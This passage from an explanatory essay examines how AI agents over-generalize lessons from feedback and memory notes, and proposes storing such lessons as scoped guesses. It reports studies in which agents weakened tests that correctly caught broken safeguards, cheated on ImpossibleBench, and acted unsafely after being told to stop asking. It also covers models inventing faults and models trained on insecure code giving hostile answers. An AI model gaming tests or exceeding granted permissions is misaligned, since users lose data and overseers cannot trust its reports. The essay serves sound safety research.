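An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the approved run that ruled out the all-edits rule. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues gave agents small pieces of correct code with outdated tests, so updating the tests was the right repair. The agents kept notes over ten such sessions and often recorded that they should update the test when it disagreed with the code. In later tasks, the test correctly failed because the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that made unknown users administrators, but the notes led agents to weaken the test.

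The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without the notes and 74% with them, although Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. An agent that has learned from approved runs could therefore be more likely to repeat the edit at step 12.

Agents extended permission to skip a question to other tasks just as easily. Users asked agents to do routine jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The researchers then tested the agents on 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, in coding and everyday life, where a question or an optional check would have revealed a problem. Without the notes, two Claude models acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With the notes,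 Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%.

Much of the over-generalization happened when the agents wrote the notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Keeping the raw transcript instead reduced the problem, but agents still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes. The judged breadth of a note didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, so a developer can't find the dangerous notes just by reading them.

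Agents also apply complaints too broadly. In another experiment, users described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam, and their frustration at being reassured instead of corrected. The resulting notes made agents invent faults in sound arguments. Opus 4.7 did so 60% of the time, up from about 1%.

These were deliberately difficult cases, but benchmarks of everyday requests show the same tendency. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same stored preference, but the preference fits only one of them. For instance, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order, but in one situation has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both situations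 properly in only 4% to 18%.

A model that recognizes the limits of a preference may still ignore them in its own answer. Most of the models did much better when they could choose from prepared replies than when they wrote their own. Claude Opus 5, for example, picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

The scores left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company". This makes the results easier to interpret, but such an answer may be the right one when the system is unsure how widely a lesson applies.

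Instructions can help when it is obvious where a preference applies. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write formal messages, for example to a tax official, for users who liked jokes or emojis in ordinary chat. The models used unsuitable preferences between 38% and 86% of the time. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task lowered its rate from 86% to 13%, and it still used most of the suitable ones. In PairPref, a stricter instruction lowered the rate at which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations only from 71% to 54%. The PairPref situations are less obvious than emojis in a letter to a tax office because the model has to infer what a change of circumstances means.

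A system could instead try to withhold irrelevant memories from the model. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested retrieval that included only memories above a set level of similarity to the request. The share of answers affected by memories from unrelated parts of the user's life fell from 56% to 24%, but the rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 23% to 71%. Grouping all the memories under headings such as health and finance, and adding new headings where needed, reduced unwanted influence by only 8.8 percentage points on average, but it didn't reduce the use of helpful memories.

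Retrieval systems often use memories where they don't apply. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found that memory systems fetched entries even when nothing in memory was relevant, and models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Overall scores were 26% to 61% lower than those of the same models without memory, partly because answers became repetitive.

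Better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem with E. When Lu and colleagues used a filter to judge whether a preference was relevant to a request, it classified the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A lesson about test edits is relevant whenever a task involves tests, including when the user wants them changed.

### Changing the model or writing a note

Users and developers can read a note, narrow it or delete it. A change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is much harder to inspect, and it can affect behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared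 when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even benign training data can damage a model's judgement about private information.

The security-class result suggests that the reason for an action affects what a model learns from it. The same edit to a test can be routine maintenance or a cover-up, depending on the request. If a developer rewards runs for passing tests, and some of them passed by secretly falsifying the tests, the model might learn something broader than how to pass tests. But Betley and colleagues trained the model to imitate bad code, whereas a thumbs-down makes an action less likely, so their result doesn't show what a penalty for step 12 would do.

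Some training methods make a lesson easier to remove. Stephan and colleagues stored the effect of each piece of feedback in its own small set of added weights. When they combined the sets for two pieces of feedback, the model followed both almost as well as it had followed each alone. A developer could remove a lesson by leaving out its weights, but couldn't tell from the weights how broadly the lesson applies.

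Notes have the opposite weakness, since an agent can read one and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 19 coding tasks built from cases where real users had corrected an agent. Across six models, agents followed 32% of the relevant preferences with no notes and 54% when the prompt included the rules that applied. The rate rose to 70% when the rules also included instructions for checking compliance and a checker used them during the task.

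### Tentative lessons and serious objections

There is a strong case for storing a lesson from one thumbs-down as a guess. For the date-parsing run, the record could contain:

- Lesson: ask before changing a test's expected answer to make it pass.
- Scope: any test in this project, unless the user has asked for the change.
- Evidence: one thumbs-down without a comment, with a link to the run.
- Rival explanations: the reformatted files, the new package, the untested claim, the delay or a mis-click.
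- Reason to revise: the user approves such a change, or objects to a similar run that left the tests alone.

If the user later complains about reformatting, the system can return to the run and reconsider what the rating meant. If it had saved only the rule "never edit tests", it would have lost the information it needed to do this.

TellOnce already does part of this. It turns a user's correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and can revise the rule after later feedback. If the meaning or scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Before using an automatic check that depends on a rule, TellOnce generates examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model has to label them correctly. In tests with simulated users, agents using TellOnce broke 35% to 69% of preferences on one benchmark, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 88%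 for the best rival system. They did about as well on the tasks as before.

TellOnce requires every rule to rest on the user's own words, so it would learn no rule from a thumbs-down without a comment. That is reasonable for most objections, because if the agent reformats some files again, for example, the user only loses a few minutes. But if the agent had deleted the only copy of the user's data, waiting for a clearer complaint could let it make the same kind of mistake again.

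As with questions about a rating, the cost of each mistake matters as well as its probability. If p is the probability that the user would object, h is the harm from going ahead and q is the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

p × h > q

Suppose asking a question does 1 unit of harm, a falsified test does 20 and an unrecoverable deletion does 10,000, and that the user's answer prevents the larger harm. The agent should ask before rewriting a test if the chance of an objection is above 5%, and before such a deletion if it is above 0.01%. In the invented posterior from the theory section, there was a 36% chance that the thumbs-down was about the edited test. If it was, and the lesson has a 90% chance of covering the time-zone test, there is about a 32% chance overall that this user would mind the agent rewriting that test. This is well above 5%, so the agent should ask, even though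 the system's explanation of the rating is probably wrong.

When a negative rating may be about a deletion, the system hardly needs to work out what the user meant before it acts. It can immediately require the agent to ask before every unrecoverable deletion, and settle the rule's exact scope later. The temporary rule shouldn't ban these deletions, because that would also stop ones the user wants.

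Needless questions waste time and can also lead users to grant dangerous permissions. In the memory experiments by Liang and colleagues, the dangerous permissions began when an agent asked about a trivial job and the user told it to stop asking. An agent that asks about every temporary file may be given the same instruction and later follow it when it should ask about a payment. This is a reason to save questions for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

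An agent should apply permissions more narrowly than objections. Applying "ask before deleting" too widely leads to some unnecessary questions, but applying "no need to ask" too widely may lose the user's data or money. So when a user says the agent needn't ask about deleting temporary files, it should stop asking about those but still ask before deleting anything else it can't restore.
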